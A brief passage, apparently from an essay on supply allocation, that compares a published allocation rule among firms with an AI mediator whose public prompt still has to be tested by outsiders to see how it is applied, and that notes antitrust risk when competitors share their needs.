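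If the firms are competitors, sharing their needs and dividing up supplies may also be illegal, as in the cases about pricing software. A published rule at least lets the supplier, other buyers and regulators see what the firms have agreed to do. An AI mediator's prompt can be public too, but outsiders would have to test the model to find out how it applies the prompt.
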